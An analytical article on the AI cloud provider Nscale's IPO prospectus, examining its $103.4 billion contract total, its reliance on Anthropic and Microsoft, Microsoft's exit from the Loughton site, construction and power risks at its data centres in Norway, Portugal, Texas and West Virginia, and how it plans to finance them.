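A company records revenue when it provides the service, but customers may pay before or after that. TCV doesn't show when the cash will arrive, and the timing makes a large difference to its value. With an average contract of 5.7 years and most deliveries still to come, the midpoint of the payments might fall around the end of 2030. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $103.4 billion paid then would be worth just under $70 billion in August 2026, before subtracting the costs of earning it.

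The Next Web (2026) reported in early September that Nscale was telling investors it could produce about $18.1 billion of revenue a year. Nscale called the figure illustrative, and it appears to be the total divided by the average contract length. It represents revenue in a year when every contract is running at once. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $414 million a year, so sales would have to grow roughly 44-fold to reach $18.1 billion.

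Most of the contract value depends on Nscale delivering capacity. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) reports that Nscale's contracts are take-or-pay, which the company believes gives it long-lasting cash flows. Such terms don't help if Nscale has no capacity to provide. Under one of the Anthropic agreements, for example, the term for each batch of capacity starts only when Anthropic accepts that batch.

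### The customers

Anthropic and Microsoft have each signed for more than 40% of the total. The figure below for other customers is the remainder.

| Customer | Contract value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | about $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | about $15.0 billion | 15% |

The words "up to" leave some doubt about the split. They may mean that part of Anthropic's order is optional, or that Anthropic will pay the full sum if Nscale delivers everything on time. If Nscale counted less than the maximum for Anthropic, the other customers account for more than 15%.

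The two big customers carry different risks. Microsoft is one of the world's richest companies. Its contracts cover sites in Norway, Portugal and Texas, so a problem at one site, such as Loughton, leaves most of the contracts' value intact.

Anthropic's order is for a single campus, Monarch in West Virginia, where it will reportedly take the first of three planned buildings, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. More than two-fifths of Nscale's contract value therefore depends on one building. The Next Web lists other Anthropic agreements from the previous year worth $50 billion with Fluidstack, another neocloud, and $45 billion with SpaceX. Together with Nscale's, these come to about $140 billion. Anthropic will probably be able to pay if demand for its models keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, it might have more computing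 capacity than it needs and good reason to hold every supplier strictly to its delivery dates.

Figure AI, an American developer of humanoid robots, is the best-known of the smaller customers. In August it committed to renting up to 100,000 GPUs, and Nscale is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal, as Deutscher reported. If Nscale pays for that stake in cash, Figure could use some of the money to pay its rent to Nscale. Nvidia's investment in Nscale, which buys Nvidia's chips, works similarly. Such deals can be sensible for both sides, but they are weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a customer that pays entirely from its own funds.

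### From $51 billion to $103 billion

Nscale's contract total doubled within about four weeks, mainly because of Anthropic. The table shows the prospectus's figures for two dates and the figures Nscale was presenting to investors in early August.

| Date | Active and contracted value | Of which active | Capacity | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $38 billion | $0.5 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
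| Early August 2026 | about $51 billion | Not reported | 831 MW | about 289,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 1,370 MW | 461,000 |

The total grew by about $13 billion in the first seven months of 2026, then by roughly $52 billion in August. Anthropic's $44.6 billion made up 85% of the August growth. The Energy Mag reported that the other $8 billion or so came from contracts with other AI developers.

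The growth in power is consistent with this explanation. Capacity rose by 539 MW. Anthropic took about 460 MW of that, which left about 79 MW for everyone else. Anthropic is paying about $97 million per megawatt over the life of its contract. At that price, 79 MW would be worth about $7.7 billion, very close to the part of the increase that did not come from Anthropic's contract.

This also suggests that Nscale counted only part of the Figure deal, if any of it. The whole order book averages about 3 kilowatts per GPU, so 100,000 GPUs would need some 300 MW, nearly four times the capacity left after Anthropic's share. Figure may have firmly committed to far fewer GPUs, with the rest optional. If so, Nscale counted fairly cautiously, and the "up to 100,000" in the headlines overstates the order.

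Nscale also seems to have left out non-binding deals. Its early August total was only 831 MW, so it can't have included all of Microsoft's letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW at Monarch. The Next Web reported that Microsoft withdrew from Monarch during the summer. Anthropic then took about a third of the capacity in Microsoft's letter.

Before the deal with Anthropic, Nscale depended mostly on Microsoft. If Microsoft's contracts were already worth $43.8 billion in early August, they made up about 86% of the $51 billion. By the end of the month, that share had halved. Nscale is less exposed to a change of plan at Microsoft than it was in July, but Microsoft and Anthropic together now hold almost exactly the share that Microsoft held before.

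### Chips, power and sites

Nscale had about 25,000 GPUs running in the summer of 2026, compared with 461,000 active and contracted at the end of August. Deutscher describes the 461,000 as additional to the GPUs already deployed, but the total more likely includes them, because it is labelled as covering both active and contracted GPUs, and The Next Web's early August figures also include the running chips in the larger number. About 5% of the GPUs were in service (5.4% if the 461,000 includes the running ones, 5.1% if it doesn't).

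The power in use was probably about 55 MW, or 4% of the 1.37 GW that Nscale lists as active and contracted. This estimate assumes that each of the 25,000 chips needs a little over 2 kilowatts, the ratio planned per GPU at Loughton. Some of the chips are older models that need less, so the true figure could be lower.

The $2.6 billion of contract value that Nscale counts as active looks realistic given its chips and revenue. It works out to $104,000 for each of 25,000 GPUs, not far below the $120,000 average in Microsoft's 2025 contract. Spread over 5.7 years, it is about $456 million a year, close to the annual rate of $414 million at which Nscale was earning revenue in the second quarter.

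The contracts Nscale has yet to deliver are worth much more per chip, at $100.8 billion for about 436,000 GPUs, or $231,000 each. Most of these are probably Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which do more work, use more electricity and cost more to buy. Anthropic also signed when demand for computing was strong. The higher price helps Nscale only if its costs have not risen by as much.

Three similar figures for power are easy to confuse, because all of them are close to 1.3 GW:

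- In March 2026, Nscale had 1.3 GW in its whole development pipeline across the UK, Norway and the US, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Customers had not necessarily signed for it.
- The first phase at Monarch is planned at 1.35 GW.
- On 31 August, customers were using or had signed for 1.37 GW across all of Nscale's sites.

The power pipeline has since grown to 10 GW. EconoTimes describes this as potential power at sites that Nscale owns or controls long-term, plus agreements to buy power. Most of the growth came when Nscale bought Monarch, where it sees room for more than 8 GW. Customers have signed for about 14% of the pipeline, and the chips now running use about 0.5%. A pipeline this large is valuable because power is so scarce, but Nscale's pipeline once included Loughton as a site that could already support 50 MW.

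Nscale has five data centres running, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, and 11 more projects in progress, according to Deutscher. Four of the five are colocation sites, where Nscale shares a building with other organisations. Nscale therefore has much more experience installing chips in shared buildings than developing whole campuses, as its largest contract requires.

### How Nscale compares with CoreWeave

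When CoreWeave was preparing to list its shares in March 2025, it reported about 360 MW of active power out of 1.3 GW contracted, or 28%. Nscale has almost the same contracted total, but only about 4% of it is active.

CoreWeave's contracted power was the electricity it had secured at data centres, whether or not customers had booked all of it, while Nscale's 1.37 GW is computing capacity that customers are using or have ordered. If CoreWeave had counted only what customers had booked, its active share would have been at least as high. The different definitions therefore do not explain the gap between the companies, which may be larger than these percentages show.

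Nscale's $103.4 billion of contracts is about 250 times its annual revenue, calculated at the rate of its latest quarter. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations, about five times its annual revenue on the same basis. Just before listing, it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with OpenAI, which raised the multiple to about nine. Nscale's total may include some revenue it has already recorded, which CoreWeave's measure excludes, but Nscale has earned too little so far for this to matter.

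The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* similarly contrasts Nscale's large backlog of contracts with how much it still has to build, and calls the company "puny".

In Nscale's defence, a company that has just won a huge contract will always have a low active share. Without Anthropic's $44.6 billion, the active part would be 4.4% of the total instead of 2.5%, but the lower share does not mean the contract left Nscale worse off. The share has also risen from 1.3% at the end of 2025, even though the total nearly tripled.

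Nscale's rate of delivery is more worrying. Active contract value grew by $2.1 billion in the first eight months of 2026, or about $260 million a month. To bring the remaining $100.8 billion into service by the end of 2028, Nscale would have to average $3.6 billion a month, almost 14 times as much. As a rough comparison, CoreWeave, which was already a much larger business, increased its active power from about 360 MW to about 850 MW during 2025. At that speed, Nscale would need around two years and eight months to deliver its remaining 1.3 GW.

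### Whether Loughton was included

The $103.4 billion probably included the Loughton agreement. Nscale counted its contracts on 31 August, about seven weeks before the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had "recently" terminated the agreement. If the agreement was still in force at the end of August, it met Nscale's description of a contract signed but not yet delivered.

There are reasons for doubt. Nscale had known since at least July that the grid connection would be late, and might have removed the contract as a precaution. It also had until 18 September to finish the prospectus, and may have known by then that Microsoft was leaving. It is unclear whether the two companies ever signed a final contract for Loughton rather than a preliminary agreement.

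The known orders don't settle the question. Sacra's counts plus the extra 30,000 chips at Narvik bring Microsoft's orders outside Britain to roughly 199,000 GPUs, or 222,000 with Loughton. Nscale had about 289,000 GPUs active and contracted in early August. That leaves about 90,000 for its other customers if Loughton is excluded and 67,000 if it is included, and both figures are plausible.

If Loughton was included, its share of the total can be estimated in several ways:

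| Method | Calculation | Share | Equivalent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 23,040 of 461,000 | 5.0% | $5.2 billion |
| Power | 50 MW of 1,370 MW | 3.6% | $3.8 billion |
| Contract price | 23,040 GPUs at $120,000 each | 2.7% | $2.8 billion |

The GPU method assumes every chip in Nscale's contracts earns the same rent. This overstates Loughton's value, because Microsoft agreed to it in 2025, when the plan was for older and cheaper chips. The power method assumes the same rent for every megawatt and has the same weakness to a lesser degree. It uses the 50 MW first phase because that was meant to power the 23,040 GPUs. The full 90 MW would be 6.6% of Nscale's capacity, but there is no evidence that Microsoft had ordered the rest.

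The contract price is the best guide to Loughton's value because it comes from the four-site deal that most likely covered Loughton. It is the $24 billion that SiliconANGLE reported divided by 200,000 GPUs, which assumes the same price per chip at every site and a firm commitment to the full sum. If part of the order was optional, Loughton was worth less than $2.8 billion.

The Loughton contract could also have been worth more, because the companies may have agreed a new price when Nscale switched the site to Vera Rubin chips. At the rate per megawatt that Anthropic later agreed, 50 MW would have been worth about $4.8 billion, or 4.7% of the total. Microsoft is unlikely to have accepted that rate, because Anthropic signed months later for a different site, but the figure is a reasonable upper limit.

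On any of these estimates, Loughton was a small part of what customers had promised Nscale. But at $2.8 billion, the lost contract was worth slightly more than all the contracts Nscale had in service at the end of August. Nscale can replace it with one order of ordinary size, although it took the company until August 2026 to bring nearly that much business into service.

### The October memo and the unchanged total

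Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, told employees in a memo that the American listing was still on schedule and that the company was aiming for a $30 billion valuation. EconoTimes described the memo on 29 October, ten days after Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal, and based its description on a report published the day before. Nothing in its account suggests that Payne gave staff a new contract total or said whether the old one had included Loughton.

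Nscale does not appear to have publicly revised the figure since then. EconoTimes still used the September prospectus figure of $103.4 billion at the end of October, as did Rijo in mid-November. The figure is correctly dated, so the later loss of a contract does not make it false, but anyone who reads it as Nscale's current position is probably counting a contract that no longer exists.

Nscale can update the $103.4 billion figure when it amends its September prospectus. The prospectus leaves the share price and the number of shares blank, and Nscale must file an amended version before it can sell any. It revised its confidential draft three times, in May, June and August, before making the document public.

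It is debatable whether the loss of Loughton alone would require a correction. A company has to correct a prospectus if a change is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants often take 5% as a starting point, and Loughton was probably below that. But investors might still care about the exit because it involved one of Nscale's two main customers and a site that could not get power. Nscale's simplest course would be to publish a new total with a later date and list the contracts it had added and removed. If nothing else had changed since August, removing Loughton would lower the total to about $100.6 billion.

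## Power and construction at Nscale's other sites

Nscale's sites in Norway, Portugal and the United States have problems of their own, though the company is right that a shortage of grid capacity around London cannot delay its contracts there. One Norwegian data centre is six months late and another has probably been delayed into 2027. Nscale's largest contract depends on a campus in West Virginia where it still has to build a gas power station.

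The prospectus lists five operating data centres with a combined 55 MW and about a dozen more in development, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026). Nscale plans at least 200 MW at each of four larger sites, in Narvik, Sines, Texas and West Virginia, as 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO* (2026) reported. The table also includes Glomfjord, a smaller Norwegian site where most of the reported problems have occurred.

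| Site | Customer | Planned size | Power source | Power available now? | Construction | Promised date and slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | ByteDance | 30 MW | Local hydroelectricity | Yes | 6.4 MW running | About six months late |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft | 230 MW | Hydroelectricity from the grid | Yes, 230 MW allocated | Three buildings going up in July 2026, none running | End of 2026, now partly or wholly 2027 |
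| Sines, Portugal | Microsoft | About 20 MW, then 200 MW more | Grid | Yes for the first phase, unconfirmed for the second | First phase probably running | First phase early 2026, second from late 2027, no known slippage |
| Barstow, Texas | Microsoft | About 240 MW, later up to 1.2 GW | Grid | Probably, at least in part | Unclear | Third quarter of 2026, possibly a year late |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Anthropic, for one building of three | 1.38 GW of computing in the first phase | Gas engines on the site | No | Site clearing in spring 2026, later progress unclear | First chips in late 2027, full first phase by mid-2028 |

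### Glomfjord

The reports of leaks, a fire and a six-month delay all concern Glomfjord, an industrial village of about 1,000 people. Narvik, where Nscale is building for Microsoft, is more than 200 kilometres away. The two sites are easy to confuse because Dina and Wheatley both described the problems without saying where they occurred.

Glomfjord's customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Microsoft has no known contract there, so its decision to keep its Norwegian contracts after leaving Loughton is not evidence that it tolerates delays of several months.

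Only 6.4 MW of the planned 30 MW, about a fifth, was running in October 2026. The causes of the delay are disputed. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* that Bloomberg's investigation attributed most of it to costly and avoidable mistakes, including major leaks in the cooling system, labour problems and a large electrical fire.

People familiar with the project gave the trade publication DCD a milder account, which ServerNews relayed. The December 2025 fire destroyed equipment that distributes electricity around the site, but temporary generators kept the cooling system running and the project lost little time. Workers repaired the leaks within weeks. Nscale had warned the customer about the delay and paid no penalties.

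According to both versions, the project is about six months late. The milder version is better for Nscale's relations with ByteDance but leaves most of the delay unexplained. If neither the fire nor the leaks caused much of the delay, the remaining explanations are slow construction and trouble with the authorities, which Nscale would find harder to dismiss as bad luck.

None of the reports identifies the local rules that held up the work. The one specific finding, by the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, was that some of Nscale's personnel records gave only a worker's first name. Workers also told Bloomberg about extremely long shifts without proper training or safety procedures.

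To catch up, Nscale wants to bring in hundreds more workers. Glomfjord has few hotel rooms left, so the company has rented the *Kalmar*, a three-storey barge with 500 beds that was once a detention centre for migrants.

Power does not seem to be the obstacle at Glomfjord. Datacenter Forum described the site as already operating at 30 MW of hydroelectricity and expanding to 60 MW. That 30 MW was probably the site's electricity supply, or older machines left from the cryptocurrency business. If all 30 MW were still in use alongside the new 6.4 MW, Glomfjord would account for 36 of Nscale's 55 MW, leaving 19 MW for the other four sites, less than Nscale planned for Sines alone.

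The missing 23.6 MW at Glomfjord is less than 2% of the 1.37 GW that Nscale's customers are using or have ordered, so the delay costs Nscale little compared with the value of its larger contracts. The delay is more worrying as evidence of how well Nscale builds. Four of its five running sites are in shared buildings, so Glomfjord is probably the only operating data centre that Nscale developed itself, and the first phase in West Virginia would be 46 times as large.

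Glomfjord was also supposed to be quick. Nscale partnered with InfraPartners, which offered a standardised design and "faster time to revenue". Nscale had also bought Kontena, a maker of prefabricated data centre units, in 2024. These units can arrive within months, while a conventional building takes 24 to 36 months, according to Computer Weekly. But workers still have to connect the pipes and electrical equipment on site, and that is where the leaks and the fire occurred.

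### Narvik

Narvik has the clearest supply of power among Nscale's large projects. The site, at Kvandal outside the town, has 230 MW of grid capacity from an existing substation. Another company had planned to make ammonia there with renewable electricity, and Nscale's Norwegian business took over the site after that project failed.

Nscale's joint venture with Aker applied in October 2025 for one of the Narvik site's main permits, a licence to build and run its electrical installations. The Norwegian energy regulator, NVE, granted it less than eight weeks later (*Anleggskonsesjon*, 2025). The state-owned Swedish power company Vattenfall has agreed to supply renewable electricity until 2031. Power in Narvik costs 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026).

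The buildings, which Epoch AI tracks in satellite images, are less advanced. Builders started the first in August 2025, and its cooling equipment looked complete by the end of May 2026. In early July they were still installing cooling on the second and third buildings, and Epoch AI thought none of the three was operating. It expected the first two to be fully operational by the end of 2026, with 92 MW for the computing equipment.

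Nscale and OpenAI planned to have 100,000 GPUs at Narvik by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Map's *Stargate Norway*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 92 MW would run about 46,000, so even if Epoch AI's forecast is right, Nscale will have less than half the planned number running on time. Vattenfall gives a later start date of 2027. Part of the delay may be because Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the customer in April and ordered newer chips for 2027.

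*Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes lenders' financing of a 108 MW data centre at Nscale's site in Norway. Nscale also has an option to borrow for another 115 MW (Nscale, 2026). Together these would use 223 MW, nearly all the power allocated to the site.

According to NVE, Nscale has also broken Norway's energy law at Narvik by starting to build without analysing how others could use the data centre's waste heat. The law requires anyone building a data centre larger than 2 MW to get such an analysis approved first. NVE warned Nscale in the summer of 2026. In September it ordered the company to deliver the analysis by 15 November or face possible fines, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). It is unclear whether Nscale met the deadline.

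A missing analysis is unlikely to stop construction, and a fine would be small compared with the cost of the chips. But Nscale also kept poor personnel records at Glomfjord, so the company may be expanding faster than its administration can manage.

Norway's transmission operator, Statnett, has proposed new technical rules that would require large data centres to stay connected during brief network faults, so that hundreds of megawatts of demand do not drop off at once. In its *Høringsinnspill for oppdatering av NVF*, Nscale Norway says the rules would directly affect how it designs and operates its data centres. If they applied to sites already under construction, Nscale might have to change equipment it has already ordered for Narvik.

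An expansion beyond 230 MW could involve a wait like Loughton's, though Microsoft's existing orders do not appear to need the extra power. Teknisk Ukeblad puts the expanded total at 290 MW, while Computer Weekly describes 290 MW on top of the first 230 MW. In March 2026 NVE (2026) licensed another company to build a 420,000-volt substation at the industrial area, with two cables about 1.6 kilometres long to the transmission network. The substation still has to be built, and the transmission network must have enough capacity to supply it.

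### Sines

Sines, on the Portuguese coast, is the only one of the four large sites where Nscale probably already has chips running. Seawater cools the first phase, which initially draws about 20 MW. The prospectus lists Portugal among the countries where Nscale has operating data centres, and the 12,600 chips planned for this phase could make up as much as half of the 25,000 Nscale had running in the summer.

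The second phase is much larger. Nscale has agreed to install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs for Microsoft from late 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). They will go into a second, 200 MW building, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*, and the agreement includes €695 million of shared infrastructure. The building would have about 3 kilowatts per chip, which is realistic for this generation.

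Start Campus, which owns the Sines site, provides the building and its power supply. Nscale therefore avoids the kind of construction work that has gone badly at Glomfjord, but it depends on Start Campus to meet a date that Nscale has promised to Microsoft. There are no reports of delay there, though the second phase is still a year away.

### Barstow

Microsoft's order at Barstow, in west Texas, is more than four times as large as the one for Loughton. Nscale's landlord, Ionic Digital, previously mined bitcoin there, so the site probably already has a substantial grid connection, though it is unclear whether all 240 MW is ready for AI servers.

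Nscale said in October 2025 that it would start delivering in the third quarter of 2026. In March 2026, Computer Weekly gave the date as the third quarter of 2027. The later date could be a typing error or an unannounced one-year delay.

The prospectus supports the later date. Nscale filed it on 18 September 2026, less than two weeks before the end of the third quarter, and did not list Texas among the places where it had a data centre running. The 55 MW running elsewhere also rules out a large installation at Barstow. A small first batch may have started running in late September, but nothing suggests that it did.

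Wheatley reported in October that the projects in Texas, Portugal and Narvik were "all still believed to be on track". That seems too optimistic about Texas unless Microsoft had already agreed to a later date. If the Texas site, at Barstow, is a year late, far more of Nscale's revenue is delayed there than at Loughton and Glomfjord combined. Nscale could settle the question by publishing an updated delivery date.

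### The gas power station at Monarch

The Monarch campus covers up to 2,250 acres beside the Ohio River in Mason County, West Virginia. It will have no grid connection when it opens. Nscale therefore avoids the kind of grid queue that stopped Loughton, but it has to build a power station with about the same capacity as Pembroke, Britain's largest gas plant.

A 2025 state law, House Bill 2014, lets the campus run its own private electricity network, or microgrid, outside most utility regulation. According to permit documents described in *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, from the newsletter measuredai, the plant would have 864 Caterpillar gas engines, each driving a 2.5 MW generator, for a total of 2.16 GW. At peak demand of about 1.8 GW the campus would need 720 of them, which leaves 144 in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance.

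With so many small engines, a single failure removes only 2.5 MW of capacity, and Nscale can start part of the campus before it has installed the whole plant. The plan has three H-shaped data centre buildings, each with 288 engines and four wings. Each wing needs about 150 MW, and Nscale can bring the wings into service one at a time.

AI training is difficult for such a plant to power because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so demand can jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The engines take about seven seconds to go from zero to full load. Nscale therefore plans to use batteries, which can absorb sudden changes and give the engines a steadier load. The campus would also have 60 emergency diesel generators, which the permit documents assume would each run for 100 hours a year.

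Caterpillar is due to deliver the engines between September 2026 and August 2027. An even pace would be 72 a month, so enough for the first building could arrive by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether deliveries have begun on time. After delivery, workers have to install the engines, connect them to gas and electrical equipment, and test them together.

The gas will come through the Prosperity Line, a 30-mile pipeline that the utility Hope Gas began building in April 2026 and aims to finish by the end of the year. Measuredai estimates that the plant would burn 300 million to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, about as much as 3 million to 4 million average British homes use.

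Nobody has announced where that gas will enter the Prosperity Line. According to Measuredai, the most likely source is Mountaineer XPress, a nearby interstate pipeline that can carry about 2.66 billion cubic feet a day. Customers have booked about 98% of that capacity. The remaining 2% would meet less than a fifth of Monarch's needs, so Nscale or its supplier would have to obtain capacity from companies that already hold it. West Virginia has plenty of gas, but Nscale still needs firm contracts to get enough of it to the campus every day.

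### Permits and dates at Monarch

Nscale applied to the state's environmental regulator on 20 April 2026 for a permit to build the plant, according to *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The plant counts as a major source of air pollution under federal rules. Catalysts should remove most of the nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, but not the carbon dioxide. If the engines ran almost all year at full power, they could emit 11 million tons of greenhouse gases, about 50 times as much as gas engines for Loughton's first phase would.

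A developer normally needs this kind of air permit before it starts building the plant, and regulators can take up to a year to decide. If they took the full year, Nscale would not get an answer until April 2027, when most of the engines would already have arrived. It is unclear whether the state has approved the permit. Residents have complained about dust and flooding from the early groundworks, and organised opponents could challenge a permit in court.

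Nscale has given several dates for the campus. It said in its prospectus that about 2 GW of power would be running by the first half of 2028. It had earlier promised the first phase by early 2028 on its website, but the current page, *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia*, describes 1.38 GW of computing as under construction and no longer gives a date. Cleanview also reports that Nscale forecast January 2027, which is not credible because workers were still clearing the site in spring 2026.

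Anthropic expects its first chips in late 2027, about 20 months after site clearing began, which is possible but fast. Computer Weekly's range of 24 to 36 months for a conventional data centre would put completion between April 2028 and April 2029. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Nscale's first building at Narvik will be running about 17 months after its construction began, but Nscale had a prepared site and an existing substation there, and the buildings are much smaller.

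Nscale may well have one wing working in late 2027 or early 2028, but it looks unlikely to finish all three buildings and the whole power station by June 2028. Delays to the second and third buildings would do less damage if Nscale has not yet sold them, but Anthropic's building has to be close to schedule. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic may end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated delivery deadline.

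### Microsoft's letter of intent

Nscale announced Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch in March 2026, together with its own purchase of the campus. The letter was never a firm order. Under it, Microsoft would take up to 1.35 GW, which was then the whole first phase, in several batches from late 2027. Microsoft would sign a multi-year contract for computing and a long-term lease on the data centre.

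Such a letter gives both companies some confidence to spend money on detailed planning before they sign a contract. Measuredai compared Microsoft's position to an option, because Microsoft had reserved capacity without committing to pay for it. Nscale had more at stake because it had to buy the site and start developing the power plant.

Journalists often described the letter as firmer than it was. In May 2026 The Next Web called it a "1.35 GW commitment", and an August article in SiliconANGLE called Microsoft the campus's anchor tenant. The Next Web later reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from Monarch during the summer. Cleanview's profile still lists Microsoft as the end customer, and Dina mentioned the letter in October as if it were still in effect.

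Anthropic's agreement for the first building, by contrast, is a signed contract. On 19 October, the day Microsoft confirmed its exit from Loughton, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was also negotiating for the second building, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026). That deal would be worth roughly another $45 billion. If Anthropic signs, Nscale will have sold about two-thirds of the first phase. Until then, the second building's customer is no more certain than it was under Microsoft's letter.

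Microsoft has also signed contracts for Narvik, Sines and Barstow. These contracts are much firmer than its letter for Monarch, though Microsoft may be able to withdraw if Nscale misses the delivery dates, as with other neoclouds.

### How the risks differ

A developer has the least control over a site that is waiting for a grid connection, like Loughton. Nscale cannot hire more people to finish another company's substation or transmission line, and the delay may last for years. But it usually learns of the delay before it has spent much on the building or chips, and it can move the customer's order elsewhere if it has suitable space and the customer agrees.

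At Glomfjord and Narvik, Nscale has power but not enough finished buildings. Such delays usually last months, and extra spending can shorten them, as with the extra workers and the barge at Glomfjord. But the developer has already spent heavily by that stage and may also have to pay for electricity or network capacity it cannot yet use.

Monarch has more requirements, because Anthropic's building needs engines, gas, permits and a working data centre at the same time. If each of those four had an 80% chance of being ready on schedule, independently of the others, the chance that all four were ready would be 41%. The real chances may be higher or lower, but the example shows why a project can be late even when each part looks fairly safe.

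The price of gas is a smaller concern. At $3.50 per million British thermal units, a typical recent American price, fuel for the whole first phase would cost roughly $450 million a year. If all three buildings earned what Anthropic has agreed to pay for the first, revenue would be about $22 billion a year, and fuel would cost about 2% of that. Even a doubling of the gas price would matter much less than a few months' delay, because each month's delay to Anthropic's building alone would hold back about $620 million of revenue.

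At Sines and Barstow, Nscale also depends on landlords. If a landlord delivers the building late, Nscale may be able to claim compensation under its lease, but it is still answerable to Microsoft. The lease and the Microsoft contract may also define a delay differently, and Nscale could owe Microsoft more than it can recover from the landlord.

These problems are mostly independent of each other, since a late transmission line in England does not slow a pipeline in West Virginia, and this supports Nscale's statement about Loughton. But the projects rely on the same managers, chips and capital, so a serious problem at one can take time and money from the others. Several will also need many workers and engineers during 2027, when Nscale expects to fill Narvik, start the second phase at Sines and bring the first part of Monarch into service.

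### The case for Nscale

Nscale's best argument is that it has power in places where its customers want to use it. The Norwegian, Portuguese and Texan sites in the table total about 720 MW, roughly half of the 1.37 GW that customers are using or have ordered. If their grid supplies are as secure as they appear, Nscale can deliver that capacity without waiting for a network company to solve a problem like Loughton's.

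Nscale's partners know how to do much of the work. Caterpillar has made generators for decades, and Start Campus was developing Sines before Nscale arrived. Nscale also hired the team from Fidelis New Energy, which had spent more than three years on the Monarch site. Much of that work has limited relevance, because Fidelis first planned to make hydrogen on the site and nobody had built a data centre there.

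Customers have also kept ordering. In spring 2026 Microsoft enlarged its orders at Narvik and Sines. Anthropic was discussing its second building after Glomfjord's problems and Loughton's grid delay had become public. Both companies can inspect the sites and plans more closely than outsiders, so their orders are evidence of confidence. But the shortage of computing may leave them with few better choices, and contracts that let them withdraw after a delay make it less risky to order from an unproven supplier.

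### The critics' case

In its September 2026 analysis, The Information argued that Nscale's unbuilt data centres undermined the $35 billion valuation it wanted, though it acknowledged that the company looked promising at first glance. This criticism is fair, because a contract with a strong customer doesn't show that Nscale can install the chips on time, even though it removes much of the doubt about who will rent them.

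In March The Information called Nscale the "riskiest AI firm", ahead of CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. It cited Nscale's short history as an independent company and the complexity of the Monarch purchase. American Intelligence & Power, which sold the campus, had launched only in January. But the people behind it had worked on the site for much longer, so the company's age is weak evidence of the quality of their plans.

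Oracle and SoftBank have much more money at stake than Nscale, so whether Nscale belongs ahead of them is debatable. But Nscale's ambitions are extreme compared with its own record. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Nscale hoped to expand to about 11 GW, 200 times the 55 MW it has running.

The critics have the stronger case on construction, and Nscale has the stronger case on power at every site except Monarch. Nscale could recover from a six-month delay at a 30 MW site. The possible one-year delay at Barstow and the tight schedule at Monarch matter much more because they affect orders worth tens of billions of dollars.

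Narvik should give the earliest useful evidence of whether Nscale can do better. Because the site has power, a strong customer and buildings that were well advanced by July 2026, little outside Nscale's control could prevent it from opening. If the first two buildings are running by early 2027, the company's other dates will be more credible.

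## How the contracts are to be financed

Nscale still has to raise at least $30 billion to build the West Virginia data centre it has promised Anthropic. At the end of September 2026 it had about $3.6 billion in cash and $5.5 billion of debt. It will have to borrow most of the money against Anthropic's future payments, and lenders will want evidence that the building, the power and the chips will be ready on time.

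### From a signed contract to a working site

A neocloud starts a project with equity, money from shareholders that it does not have to repay. Equity pays for land, design work, permits and deposits on equipment. At that stage, a lender would have little to seize and sell if the project failed.

A contract with a strong customer lets a neocloud borrow. The neocloud often sets up a separate company for the project, called a special-purpose vehicle. In August 2026, for example, Nscale (2026) announced a loan for its Texas site through Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV. Such a company normally owns the chips, receives the customer's payments and owes the debt. If it cannot pay, the lenders can take the chips and the customer's payments, but they usually have little claim on the rest of the group unless the parent company has guaranteed the debt.

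Lenders rarely cover the whole cost. The neocloud raises the rest from equity or from customers who prepay part of the rent, as Microsoft agreed to do for IREN. A prepayment is usually cheaper than a loan, though the customer may want a lower price in return.

Nscale's equipment loans are mostly delayed-draw term loans. The lenders promise a maximum sum, and Nscale borrows it in stages as it installs the hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. A borrower pays full interest only on what it has borrowed, and usually a small fee on the rest.

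Before paying out each part of a loan, lenders typically require a customer contract that is still in force, the borrower's own share of the money, the main permits and a firm date for power. If a project is late or over budget, they can usually hold back further money until the owner puts in more equity. Once the customer has accepted the chips, its rent normally goes into an account that the lenders control. The rent covers running costs and loan payments first, and the owner gets what is left.

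Loughton could not have met these conditions. If lenders had covered 80% of the roughly $2.5 billion for its first servers, Nscale would have needed a $2 billion loan and $500 million of its own. Without adequate power at the site, Nscale would have received no rent to repay the loan. Lenders' commitments also normally expire after a year or two, so Nscale would have had to negotiate a new loan for the 2030s. Microsoft's exit then removed the contract that any lender would have relied on.

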